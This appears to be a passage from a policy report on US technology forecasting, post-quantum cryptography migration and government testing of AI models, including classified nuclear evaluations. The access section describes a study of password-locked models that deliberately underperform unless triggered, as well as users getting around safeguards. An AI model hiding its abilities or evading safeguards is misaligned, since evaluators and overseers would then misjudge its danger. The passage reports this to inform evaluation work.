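Publication counts are also easy to misread. At a Senate hearing in September 2024, the energy committee's chairman, Joe Manchin, displayed a chart of countries' shares of high-quality research papers. In AI, China had 37% and the United States 13%. Manchin said China had "37 percent more capabilities" (hearing transcript, Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research*, 2025). But a share of papers does not measure capability, and American companies had the strongest AI models at the time. Manchin did have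 a sensible reason for counting papers, since the US government did not trust China's reported spending. Paper counts can help show where a country is putting its effort, but analysts need other evidence to judge what it can do.

### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for questions with clear answers, and the organisers score those forecasts once the answers are known. IARPA ran the best-known one from 2011 to 2015 through its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme. Five research teams competed on nearly 500 questions, mostly about world politics and mostly with answers due within a year.

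The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won easily. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the project beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams. Mellers and colleagues found in 2014 that short training in probability, working in teams, and grouping the best forecasters together each improved accuracy. The project called the top 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters". The popular claim that they beat intelligence analysts with classified access by 30% overstates the evidence, which comes from comparing a carefully weighted combination of the project's forecasts with prices on the analysts' internal prediction market.

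IARPA also tried crowd forecasting on science and technology through SciCast, a prediction market at George Mason University. Its forecasts were about a fifth more accurate than a simple average of its users' estimates, which was a smaller gain.

Sudden progress is harder to forecast, and superforecasters' skill at predicting elections and wars did not carry over to the fast-changing field of AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI specialists for the probability that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave 2.3% and the specialists 8.6%, but AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025.

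### Scoring two forecasters

ACE scored its forecasters with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. In its simplest form, you take the forecast probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The final score is the average over all questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. (ACE used the original form, which gives scores twice as large.)

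Suppose Maya and Luis each answer ten questions, such as "Will a company sell a DNA synthesiser for under $10,000 by the end of next year?" They agree on which five events are likely, but Maya gives each likely event a probability of 80% and each unlikely one 20%, while Luis gives them 95% and 5%. Four of the five likely events happen, and so does one of the five unlikely ones.

| Result | Questions | Maya's forecast | Maya's score on each | Luis's forecast | Luis's score on each |
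|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely event happened | 4 | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Likely event did not happen | 1 | 80% | 0.64 | 95% | 0.9025 |
| Unlikely event did not happen | 4 | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Unlikely event happened | 1 | 20% | 0.64 | 5% | 0.9025 |
| **Average** | **10** | | **0.16** | | **0.1825** |

Luis does better than Maya on eight of the ten questions and still loses overall, because squaring makes a confident mistake expensive.

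Maya and Luis differ only in calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often things happen. Events that Maya calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time, so she is perfectly calibrated. Luis is off by 15 percentage points in both groups, and 0.15 squared is 0.0225, the gap between their scores. An agency that knows his record can correct for this by reading his 95% as 80% and his 5% as 20%.

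If Luis dismisses 100 technologies, giving each a 5% chance of arriving, his agency will prepare for about five of them to arrive, but about 20 will, because the technologies he puts at 5% actually arrive 20% of the time.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still give no help in choosing what to watch. Someone who answered 50% every time would also be perfectly calibrated here, since half the events happened, but would score 0.25. Maya and Luis do better because they can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

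Ten questions are also too few to judge a forecaster. If one of the two surprises had gone the other way, Luis would have won by 0.0925 to 0.10. The problem is much worse for catastrophes because they are so rare. If an event has a 1% chance each year, a forecaster who correctly says 1% will have an average score of 0.0099, and one who says it is impossible will average 0.0100. It would take centuries of results to tell them apart, so tournaments are better suited to forecasting the indicators that precede a disaster than the disaster itself.

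### Official lists

The White House's National Science and Technology Council published a list of critical and emerging technologies in 2020 and updated it in 2022 and 2024. The 2024 edition covers 18 fields, including advanced computing, AI, biotechnologies and quantum information, each with subfields. Such a list gives agencies common terms and helps officials decide which fields to focus on when they review exports, foreign investment and visas.

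The list is much less useful for ranking. The council said it did not set priorities for policy or funding, and a heading as broad as "biotechnologies" covers nearly everything from vaccines to biofuels. Agencies also have reasons to get their own fields included and few reasons to remove any. In November 2025 the Pentagon cut its separate list of critical technology areas from 14 to 6. The shorter list does set priorities, but among technologies the Pentagon wants to build, which may differ from those it should guard against.

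### The Office of Technology Assessment and GAO

Congress once had its own agency for this work, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. For each study, OTA's staff worked with a panel of outside experts and interested groups, and set out policy options without recommending one. OTA published about 750 reports in all, including a 1993 study of the risks from the proliferation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

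The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which cost about $22 million a year, closed in September 1995, after Republicans won both houses of Congress and promised to cut spending, starting with Congress's own. Critics argued that OTA's studies often arrived too late to inform votes and that other bodies could do the work. The complaint about delay was fair, but much of the delay came from the panels and reviews that made the reports credible to both parties. Some Republicans also remembered OTA's sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the law that created it.

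GAO, Congress's auditor, has since taken over part of the job. It began with a trial assessment of biometric border technology in 2002 and set up a science and technology team in 2019. The team writes long assessments as well as two-page "spotlights" for members of Congress who need information quickly.

GAO has also tried horizon scanning. For *Long-Range Emerging Threats Facing the United States* (2018), it surveyed 45 organisations in the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The survey produced a list of 26 threats, including AI, quantum information science, biotechnology and infectious disease, a year before COVID-19 appeared. GAO grouped the threats but did not rank them, so the report does not help officials decide which to fund first.

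### The intelligence agencies' long-range forecasters

The National Intelligence Council writes the intelligence agencies' joint estimates. For almost three decades, starting in 1997, it also published a long-range *Global Trends* report every four or five years. Its Strategic Futures Group later ran the series. *National Intelligence Council*, a page from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), describes the aim as helping each new administration prepare for "an array of possible futures" without making a specific prediction.

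QOSHE's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, a repost of a column by the former intelligence officer Paul Pillar, credits earlier editions with foreseeing the possibility of global pandemics. The 2008 edition described a new respiratory disease spreading worldwide, possibly from China. But a report that describes many possible futures will usually include one that comes true, and nobody can calculate a Brier score for a report that gives no probabilities.

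In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, abolished the Strategic Futures Group and stopped the next *Global Trends*, which was already in draft. According to an ODNI fact sheet, the draft violated "professional analytic tradecraft standards" and pushed a political agenda. But former officials told The New York Times that the report's material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow's *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. ODNI has not released the draft, so outsiders cannot judge its quality.

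Gabbard also scaled back the centres that tracked weapons proliferation, biosecurity and cyber threats, and moved their core functions into the National Intelligence Council and another part of the office. IARPA was told to fund solutions to near-term problems rather than "long-term concepts". Programmes like FUSE and ACE, which each ran for years before anyone knew whether they would work, would now be harder to justify.

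Gabbard resigned in May 2026. In June the official in charge of the council and several of its senior staff also left, according to Griffin's *Estimating the estimators*. The agencies still assess current threats, but no public unit has replaced the one that looked 15 to 20 years ahead. In September 2026, a year after that unit closed, the House Intelligence Committee warned that a "failure of imagination" about AI and other emerging technologies could lead to a disaster like 9/11, according to International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026).

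### The Energy Department's emerging technology office

In September 2023 a Senate committee was considering whether to create an Office of Critical and Emerging Technology in the Energy Department. Writing for the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit, Kaushik (2023) supported the proposal in *Recent Advances in Artificial Intelligence and the Department of Energy’s Role*. He argued that the office would assess American competitiveness, prepare the country for "emerging technology surprises" and coordinate quick responses with the Pentagon and the intelligence director. He also wanted it to be a hub for the department's laboratories. To show the urgency, he cited an Australian think tank's finding that China led in 37 of 44 critical technologies, a ranking that also relies on research papers.

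President Biden required the office in his October 2023 order on AI, before Congress acted, and the department opened it that December, according to *DOE Launches Critical and Emerging Technology Office* (Taylor, 2023). It grew out of an AI office from the first Trump administration. The new office's director, Helena Fu, told a House committee that working with other countries helps the United States "avoid strategic surprise".

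In practice, the office spent much of its effort promoting technology. Latitude Media lists the office's main products in its first year as a report on how AI could help the electricity grid and a proposal for a large scientific AI programme. The proposal also addressed safety, since the Senate bill to authorise it included a risk evaluation programme and checks on new language models. The office published no regular ranking of dangerous technologies, although detecting surprises had been part of the argument for creating it.

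The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) still listed the office in October 2025, nine months after President Trump revoked the order that created it. A month later, the office disappeared from the department's organisation chart. FedScoop suggested that a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum might have taken over some of its work. McKenzie (2025), in *DOE Creates New Fusion Office as Part of Major Reorganization*, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) both reported that the office had been renamed the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps.

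The department's budget papers support the claim that the office was renamed. The Department of Energy's *Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $3 million and eight staff to coordinate work on emerging technologies across the department. It lists no separate funding for the office in 2025 or 2026, so the office presumably relied on borrowed staff or other budgets. The office still exists, but it is small and focused on planning. It uses horizon scanning to write technology roadmaps, which guide the department's research spending. The request does not mention warning other agencies about threats.

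### The science advisers' report

The newest attempt is the report on AI risks that the Super Intelligence Force commissioned from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council had not published it by 4 December 2026.

Trump set up the council in its current form by executive order, and the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) named its first members only in March. Gold reports that the 120-day limit applies to the task force, so the council's report may not arrive by mid-February either. Meanwhile, on 3 December, the task force's leaders and AI company executives set deadlines for four goals of their voluntary accord, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

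The report will be most useful if it ranks the risks, gives probabilities and names indicators that someone can check later. Reports from expert panels often do none of these.

### False alarms and missed surprises

In 1999 physicists led by Carl Collins at the University of Texas at Dallas reported that X-rays could make a rare form of hafnium release its stored nuclear energy on demand. If true, this might have led to a very small and powerful bomb, and the Pentagon put the idea on its list of militarily critical technologies. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, doubted the claim. In 2001 a team that included scientists from the Argonne, Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories published a test that used much more intense X-rays and found no effect. The Pentagon's research agency kept planning a hafnium programme until Congress cut the funding in 2004. Sharon Weinberger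 tells the story in *Imaginary Weapons* (2006).

Taking the claim seriously was reasonable, because the possible danger was large relative to the resources needed to check it. The mistake was continuing after a better experiment had failed. A rule agreed in advance, such as dropping the idea unless an independent laboratory could reproduce the result, would have ended the work three years earlier.

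American intelligence made the opposite error with the Soviet atomic bomb, expecting it later than it came. On 20 September 1949 a CIA memorandum put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the most probable date at mid-1953. The Soviet Union had already tested one on 29 August. Griffin counts the test among the surprises that led the CIA to bring social scientists into its analysis.

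The forecast's most probable date was off by four years, which was forgivable given how little analysts knew about Soviet uranium supplies. Calling mid-1950 the earliest *possible* date was a worse error, because it ruled out an earlier test. The Air Force had not relied on the forecast and was already flying aircraft that sampled the air for radioactive dust. On 3 September, one of them picked up debris from the test, and President Truman announced the Soviet explosion 20 days later.

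Even an accurate early warning may change little. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE was a direct threat to American networks. Many small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), and Congress later had to pay to have it removed.

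## Preparing for quantum computers that break encryption

No quantum computer can yet break the encryption that protects bank transfers and government email, but federal agencies have been preparing since 2015 for one that can. This preparation is the most complete example of a science agency acting on a threat before it exists. NIST ran a public search for encryption that could withstand such a computer and published the results as standards. The White House has ordered civilian agencies to adopt them, but installation has been slow.

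### How the attack would work

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret over an open line. In RSA, one of the main methods, the recipient multiplies two secret prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but reading the message requires the primes. RSA-2048, a common version, uses a product 617 digits long. With the best known method, an ordinary computer needs about 2^112 operations to recover the primes, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). At a billion billion operations a second, that would take about 165 million years.

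In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a much faster way for quantum computers to find a number's prime factors, using a repeating pattern. For example, dividing the powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on) by 15 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, which repeat every four steps. Half of four is two, and 2 squared is 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the prime factors of 15. Much the same method works for a 617-digit number, sometimes after a few tries, but the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can process a huge number of powers together and make the wrong answers cancel out, as overlapping waves can, so that a measurement reveals the pattern's length.

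Elliptic-curve cryptography, the main alternative to RSA, has a similar hidden pattern and the same weakness, but symmetric encryption, in which both sides already share a key, has neither. In slides on NIST's plans, Regenscheid (2026) confirms that the agency will keep approving the stronger forms of symmetric encryption.

Most systems use a public-key method to agree on a key and then switch to symmetric encryption for the data. Someone who records a whole conversation today also records the exchange that set up the key, and could later use a quantum computer to work out the key and read the rest. This attack is known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Upgrading the encryption afterwards does not protect the recorded conversation, because the eavesdropper already has a copy.

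Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, also depend on public-key methods. Replacing them is slightly less urgent, because nobody can later forge a login that took place in 2026.

### Mosca's inequality

The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca reduced the question of timing to one comparison. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years it takes to replace the encryption, and z the years until an adversary has a machine that can break it. If x + y is greater than z, the adversary will be able to read some of the data while it still needs to be secret.

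Here, y is four years, because civilian agencies have until the end of 2030 to protect key exchange in their most important systems. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports a warning from Microsoft and other companies that a quantum computer that can break encryption could appear within five years, which gives an early forecast of z = 5. A late forecast is z = 20, the far end of the 10 to 20 years that some experts gave in GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026). An agency might hold both the names of secret informants, which need protection for 50 years, and payment card numbers, which expire after three.

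| Data | x + y | Early forecast (z = 5) | Late forecast (z = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informants' names (x = 50) | 54 | Exposed | Exposed |
| Card numbers (x = 3) | 7 | Exposed by 2 years | Safe by 13 years |

The two years in the bottom row mean that card numbers sent during the last two years of the migration would still be valid when the machine arrived. The risk to the cards therefore depends heavily on which forecast is right.

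An informant's name sent in 2026 must stay secret until 2076, but even under the later forecast, a quantum computer able to break the encryption arrives in 2046. Every name that an eavesdropper records before the migration to quantum-resistant encryption ends is at risk under both forecasts, so the agency can act without deciding which date is right.

A slow migration can also expose data that would otherwise be safe. NIST estimates that replacing the old algorithms across all deployed technology could take 10 to 20 years, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). If migration takes 20 years (y = 20), the card numbers are exposed even under the late forecast, because the total of 23 years exceeds the forecast's 20.

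### How large the machine must be

z is the hardest term to estimate. It depends partly on how many qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, the attack needs. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so engineers combine many of them into one reliable "logical" qubit. *Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026) gives a deliberately simple calculation for RSA-2048, in which the attack needs 4,096 logical qubits, each made of 729 physical ones, or about 3 million physical qubits in total. Serious estimates also include each step of the computation and how long it takes.

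In 2012, Austin Fowler and colleagues estimated that a quantum computer would need about a billion physical qubits to break encryption by factoring. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå cut this to 20 million in 2019, and Gidney reduced it to under a million in 2025. The last two estimates assume the same hardware, with one error per thousand operations and each qubit connected only to its neighbours on a flat grid, so the twentyfold drop came from better methods alone. Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher had shown how to factor a number with far fewer logical qubits but many more operations, and Gidney found a practical way to do it. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* explains that this reduced the number of logical qubits from about 6,200 to about 1,400.

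The lower figures from 2026 assume different machines. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) assumes qubits made of individual atoms held in place by light. The newest estimate, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (October 2026), assumes superconducting "cat" qubits. Their design suppresses one of the two main kinds of error, so there is less to correct.

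| Published | Type of machine | Physical qubits to break RSA-2048 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Superconducting, flat grid | About 1 billion | About a day |
| 2019 | Superconducting, flat grid | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025 | Superconducting, flat grid | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| March 2026 | Atoms | About 102,000 | 97 days |
| October 2026 | Superconducting cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

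The latest figures in the table rely on both better methods and hardware that nobody has built at the necessary scale, so the fall of almost 900 times in seven years is not a single trend. Amazon's 2025 chip had five cat qubits. Atom machines are further along, with more than 6,000 atoms trapped in one array and error-corrected processing on up to 500. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) raises a similar hardware concern about Pinnacle, a design that might break RSA-2048 in about a month with fewer than 100,000 superconducting qubits. Each qubit would need connections to ten others, some of them far away, and the paper considers a simpler machine with half a million qubits a more feasible way to break elliptic curves.

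Quantum computers may break elliptic-curve cryptography before RSA. On cat qubits, breaking the curve that Bitcoin uses would take at most 30,000 qubits and one hour, while breaking RSA-2048 would take more than three days on a machine of similar size.

The cat-qubit paper also proposes an easier test problem, which would take about 6,700 qubits and 21 minutes to solve. A solution would be a good indicator to watch for, although a government that solved the problem in secret would have no reason to publish the result.

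### The public competition

The NSA announced in August 2015 that it planned to move to quantum-resistant algorithms, and NIST invited proposals for them from around the world in December 2016. NIST had a particular reason to work in public, because documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in a random-number generator that NIST had adopted as a standard. People would have been reluctant to accept a replacement for most of the world's public-key encryption if it had been developed in secret.

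NIST received 82 submissions and accepted 69 as complete. It published the 69, and cryptographers tried to break them. They broke some within weeks. By 2020 NIST had seven finalists and eight alternates.

Two of the candidates broken later had survived years of study. In February 2022, Ward Beullens broke the smallest version of Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. That July, NIST kept SIKE, a method for exchanging keys, for another round of the competition. By the end of the month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru had broken its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Neither attack needed a quantum computer. If NIST had picked one of these methods in 2018 to save time, agencies trying to protect themselves against a future quantum computer might have adopted a method that a laptop could break.

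NIST (2024) published its first three post-quantum standards on 13 August 2024. ML-KEM is for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA is slower than ML-DSA and produces larger signatures, but its security does not depend on lattices, so it is a fallback if someone finds a weakness in the lattice-based methods. NIST is still looking for other signature methods and released a report on the second round of that search in May 2026, according to its *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page.

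The new signatures are large, which is inconvenient for small devices and slow networks. Regenscheid lists 2,420 bytes for a signature from the smallest version of ML-DSA, compared with 384 for a version of RSA with similar security against ordinary computers.

### Deadlines and progress in 2026

In May 2022 President Biden set 2035 as the goal for moving federal systems to the new quantum-resistant algorithms. *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (Executive Order 14412, White House, 2026), which President Trump issued in June 2026, set earlier deadlines for part of that work. Civilian agencies must switch their most important systems to quantum-resistant key exchange by the end of 2030 and to quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031. By 19 December 2026, officials must also propose a procurement rule that would require many contractors to comply by the end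 of 2030.

Two days later the White House budget office sent agencies their instructions, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026). Agencies must take stock of their encryption in 2026 and 2027, run pilots until 2028, and then move the priority systems, leaving the rest until 2035. They may use hybrid encryption, which combines an old method with a new one so that an attacker must break both. They must also make their systems "agile", meaning that staff can swap an algorithm without rebuilding the software. Both precautions help if a new algorithm turns out to be breakable, as SIKE did.

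The NSA has a separate programme for classified and military networks, with full migration to post-quantum cryptography due by 2035, according to GuidePoint Security's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The NSA director must send the president a first progress report by 19 December.

In October 2026, NIST finalized the dates for retiring RSA and elliptic-curve methods in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), which it had drafted in November 2024. NIST will deprecate these methods after 2030, which means agencies use them at their own risk, and disallow them after 2035. The draft deprecated only the weaker versions in 2030, as a copy kept by the energy standards body NAESB shows, and left the stronger ones fully approved until NIST disallowed them. Mike Gardiner called this sudden change "odd" on the day the draft came out, in a public discussion,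 *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2024), and asked why NIST did not deprecate everything earlier. The final version deprecates all key sizes after 2030, according to Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*.

Federal agencies are not ready for quantum computers that break encryption. GAO examined 24 agencies and found that none had fully carried out the three preparatory practices it checked, which included listing the encryption they use and working out the funding they need. They lacked cryptography experts and plans for testing. GAO first issued these findings in a restricted report in September 2025, before the new order, but there is little sign that agencies have improved much since. At a panel covered by FedTech (2026), experts said many agencies cannot confidently identify the encryption that now protects their systems.

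Some of the delay is outside the agencies' control. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs federal research centres, found that suppliers are already shipping products for the new key exchange but are behind on signatures (summarised in Ivezic, 2026, *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*). The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's property and purchasing, is only now helping agencies test quantum-resistant systems for logging in and entering buildings (Pomeroy, 2026, *GSA Leads the Transition to Quantum-Resistant Technology*).

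Leadership has improved, at least on paper. In 2024 GAO criticised the lack of a single organisation responsible for coordinating the national strategy. The June order puts the budget office and the National Cyber Director jointly in charge.

The White House estimated in July 2024 that moving priority civilian systems to quantum-resistant encryption would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. That estimate excludes systems the NSA oversees and assumed the slower timetable. The June order provides no money or new total. Each agency had to include its own cost estimate in a migration plan due on 22 October.

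### Whether AI has changed the timetable

AI does not appear to have moved any federal deadline or changed any standard so far. Trump's order and Vought's memorandum both give quantum computers as the reason for hurrying, and neither mentions AI, though NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions about Post-Quantum Cryptography* now includes "Can AI break encryption?"

In *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026), AI agents helped write computer-checked proofs that Shor's algorithm works against RSA-2048 and a common elliptic curve. The proofs make the threat more certain, but they don't reduce the size of the quantum computer needed for the attack.

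An AI system that discovered a weakness in lattice problems would matter much more. An attack using that weakness might need only an ordinary computer, as the attacks on Rainbow and SIKE did, and agencies could not see it coming by counting qubits. Agencies that can swap algorithms quickly would be in a far better position than those that had only met the 2030 deadline.

### What AI and biotechnology lack

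Estimates of the quantum computer needed to break encryption have varied enormously, but researchers can compare them because they all describe the same attack, the one based on Shor's proof. They can also check hardware makers' progress against these estimates. AI evaluators have no comparable theorem for calculating from a model's size or training whether it will help someone make a weapon, so they have to test the model once it exists. Biologists face a similar problem, because they often cannot tell from a pathogen's genetic sequence how well it will spread, and some experiments that would show this are dangerous.

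The competition also worked because researchers could safely publish attacks. Nobody's secrets depended on Rainbow or SIKE, so breaking them in public only removed bad candidates. But a detailed account of how an AI model helped with a pathogen could help an attacker, so evaluators keep much of that evidence private, and fewer outsiders can check their work.

Above all, NIST could replace the vulnerable algorithms. The new ones run on ordinary computers and protect an agency's future messages without any cooperation from whoever builds the quantum computer. Biology has only partial equivalents, such as cleaner indoor air and vaccines for known diseases, and nobody can replace the human immune system. In AI, one company's safeguards don't affect a rival's model. The closest match is in cybersecurity, where software owners can fix flaws before an AI system finds them, but they must fix them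 one at a time and may have only weeks.

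## Getting access to AI models and to classified knowledge

The company that built an AI model usually decides whether evaluators get access to test it. Evaluators also need classified knowledge to test for some dangers. For nuclear weapons, the law makes it hard to bring the government's classified knowledge together with the companies' models.

### The agreements with developers

In August 2024, the Commerce AI center, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies promised it access to "major new models" before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Within four months, the center and its British counterpart had tested one unreleased model from each company.

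The center later renegotiated both agreements to fit the narrower mandate it received in 2025. On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center can test models before and after release. Testing after release matters because developers keep updating their models and users keep finding new ways around safeguards. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. By May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

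Experts from other agencies can join these tests and give regular feedback through TRAINS, an interagency task force that the center chairs. Its subjects include critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities, and nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber risks. Members contribute expertise and equipment, and they develop new tests together. In 2024, NIST announced the task force as a way to carry out NSM-25. President Trump has since rescinded that memorandum, so the task force now depends on its members' own legal powers and their willingness to continue.

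Much about the agreements is not public. NIST's announcement does not specify how many days testers get before a release, what happens if a company releases a model before they finish, which models the center has tested, or what it found. The Congressional Research Service points out that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. The center has since stopped publishing its research, as ABC News reported in November.

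The White House has been just as secretive about its separate framework for models with advanced hacking abilities, which asks developers for 30 days of early access. It announced on 3 August that the framework was final, but did not release the document, the test metrics or the start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the document was still unpublished. Outsiders can currently confirm that federal testing takes place, but they cannot confirm how good it is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to trust institutions on faith when it could have evidence it can check.

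### What each level of access allows

How much testers can conclude depends on the kind of access they have.

| Access | What testers can do | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Ask questions as any customer would | What a customer could get from the model with its current safeguards |
| Version with reduced safeguards | Ask the same questions with few or no refusals | What someone could get after defeating the safeguards |
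| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Whether it has abilities that ordinary questions do not bring out |
| Access inside the company | Read internal test results and training records, question staff | Whether the company's own account of the model is accurate |
| Weights on government computers | Run the technical tests above with secret questions, unseen by the company | Whether the model gives help that only people with classified knowledge could recognise |

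A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. They do not replace access inside the company that developed the model, because they contain no record of how the company trained it or what its staff worried about.

Suppose a tester with an ordinary account asks a model 200 difficult questions about dangerous biology. The model refuses 160 and answers 40, 30 of them correctly, so the tester knows it can score at least 15%. But it might have been able to answer all 160 refused questions correctly, so the true figure could be as high as 190 out of 200, or 95%. With the safeguards removed, the model answers all 200 questions and gets 130 right, or 65%. The tester now knows that the safeguards were blocking most of the correct answers the model could give.

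Both tests are useful because the first measures how well the safeguards work and the second measures the danger if they fail. An agency with only an ordinary account cannot tell whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or has safeguards that block access to it.

A model may also perform below its ability without refusing to answer. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform poorly unless the question contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to restore the hidden ability without the password. A tester who can only ask questions may therefore underestimate a model. Because the researchers hid the abilities deliberately, the study does not show how often this happens in commercial models.

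In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued more broadly that auditors should be able to examine a model's internal workings and see the developer's documents, data and test results. More access is riskier for the developer, because each additional person who can reach the weights could leak them. A version with reduced safeguards is probably the best compromise for most federal tests, because it removes the largest source of error and the weights can stay on the company's computers.

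Testers cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, whatever their level of access. They may have used poor prompts or given up too soon, and a determined attacker may have more time.

### Restricted Data

Testing AI models on nuclear weapons knowledge raises a second problem, because a company cannot legally see the information it would need to mark the answers. The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes anything the government has declassified.

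Unlike most secrets, Restricted Data is classified without an official deciding that it should be, which is why lawyers call it "born secret". A physicist working privately, who has never seen a classified document, could in principle produce some. Anyone who passes Restricted Data to another person with reason to believe it will harm the United States or help a foreign country faces up to ten years in prison, or up to life if the harm is intentional.

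An AI company may want to test whether its model can answer a weapons question whose answer is classified. Its staff can write the question, but without clearances they cannot look up the answer. Cleared staff at Los Alamos cannot tell them either, because the Energy Department's "no comment" policy stops cleared staff from confirming or denying classified information that appears in public. If the company's own physicists worked out the answer, their answer key could itself be Restricted Data, and they would have no approved place to keep it and no authority to show it to colleagues.

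A company can safely test its model on published nuclear physics, but this mostly measures how much textbook material the model has learned. The company needs the Energy Department's help to find out whether the model fills in what the textbooks leave out. Anthropic worked with NNSA for the same reason when it wanted a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations.

The courts have never fully settled how far the law reaches. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop it from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, which Howard Morland had written using public sources and interviews. A judge temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on whether the government can restrict information that a private citizen worked out. An AI company might win such a case today, but its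 staff would risk prosecution by running the test themselves, whereas NNSA can run it legally.

### Bringing a model to the secrets

The model has to be tested where the classified information is held, because that information cannot be sent to the company. The people who write and grade the test questions need a Q clearance, the Energy Department's approval for access to the more sensitive Restricted Data. Getting one can take months, so it helps to use laboratory staff who already have it. A few of the company's engineers may also need clearances, because otherwise nobody at the company can be told exactly what went wrong.

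The testers also need a secure room and a computer network with no connection to the internet. Typing a classified question into an ordinary chatbot would send it to the company's servers, which would be a security breach. The company therefore has to copy the model's weights, and the software that runs them, onto government-approved computers or into the separate data centres that some cloud companies run for classified work. The computers must have suitable chips and enough memory, and someone has to check that the copy behaves like the original.

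In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at the three weapons laboratories. The purpose was to use the model for research, not to test it, but the agreement showed that a leading developer would put its model weights on a government machine. NSM-25 had required NNSA to have the legal and technical means for such transfers ready. That requirement lapsed with the memorandum, but NNSA can keep the arrangements it made.

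After the test, the computer's logs contain classified questions and perhaps classified answers, so the testers cannot send the logs to the company. A trained reviewer has to decide what the testers may tell the company, which might be as little as a warning that the model is too helpful on a certain topic.

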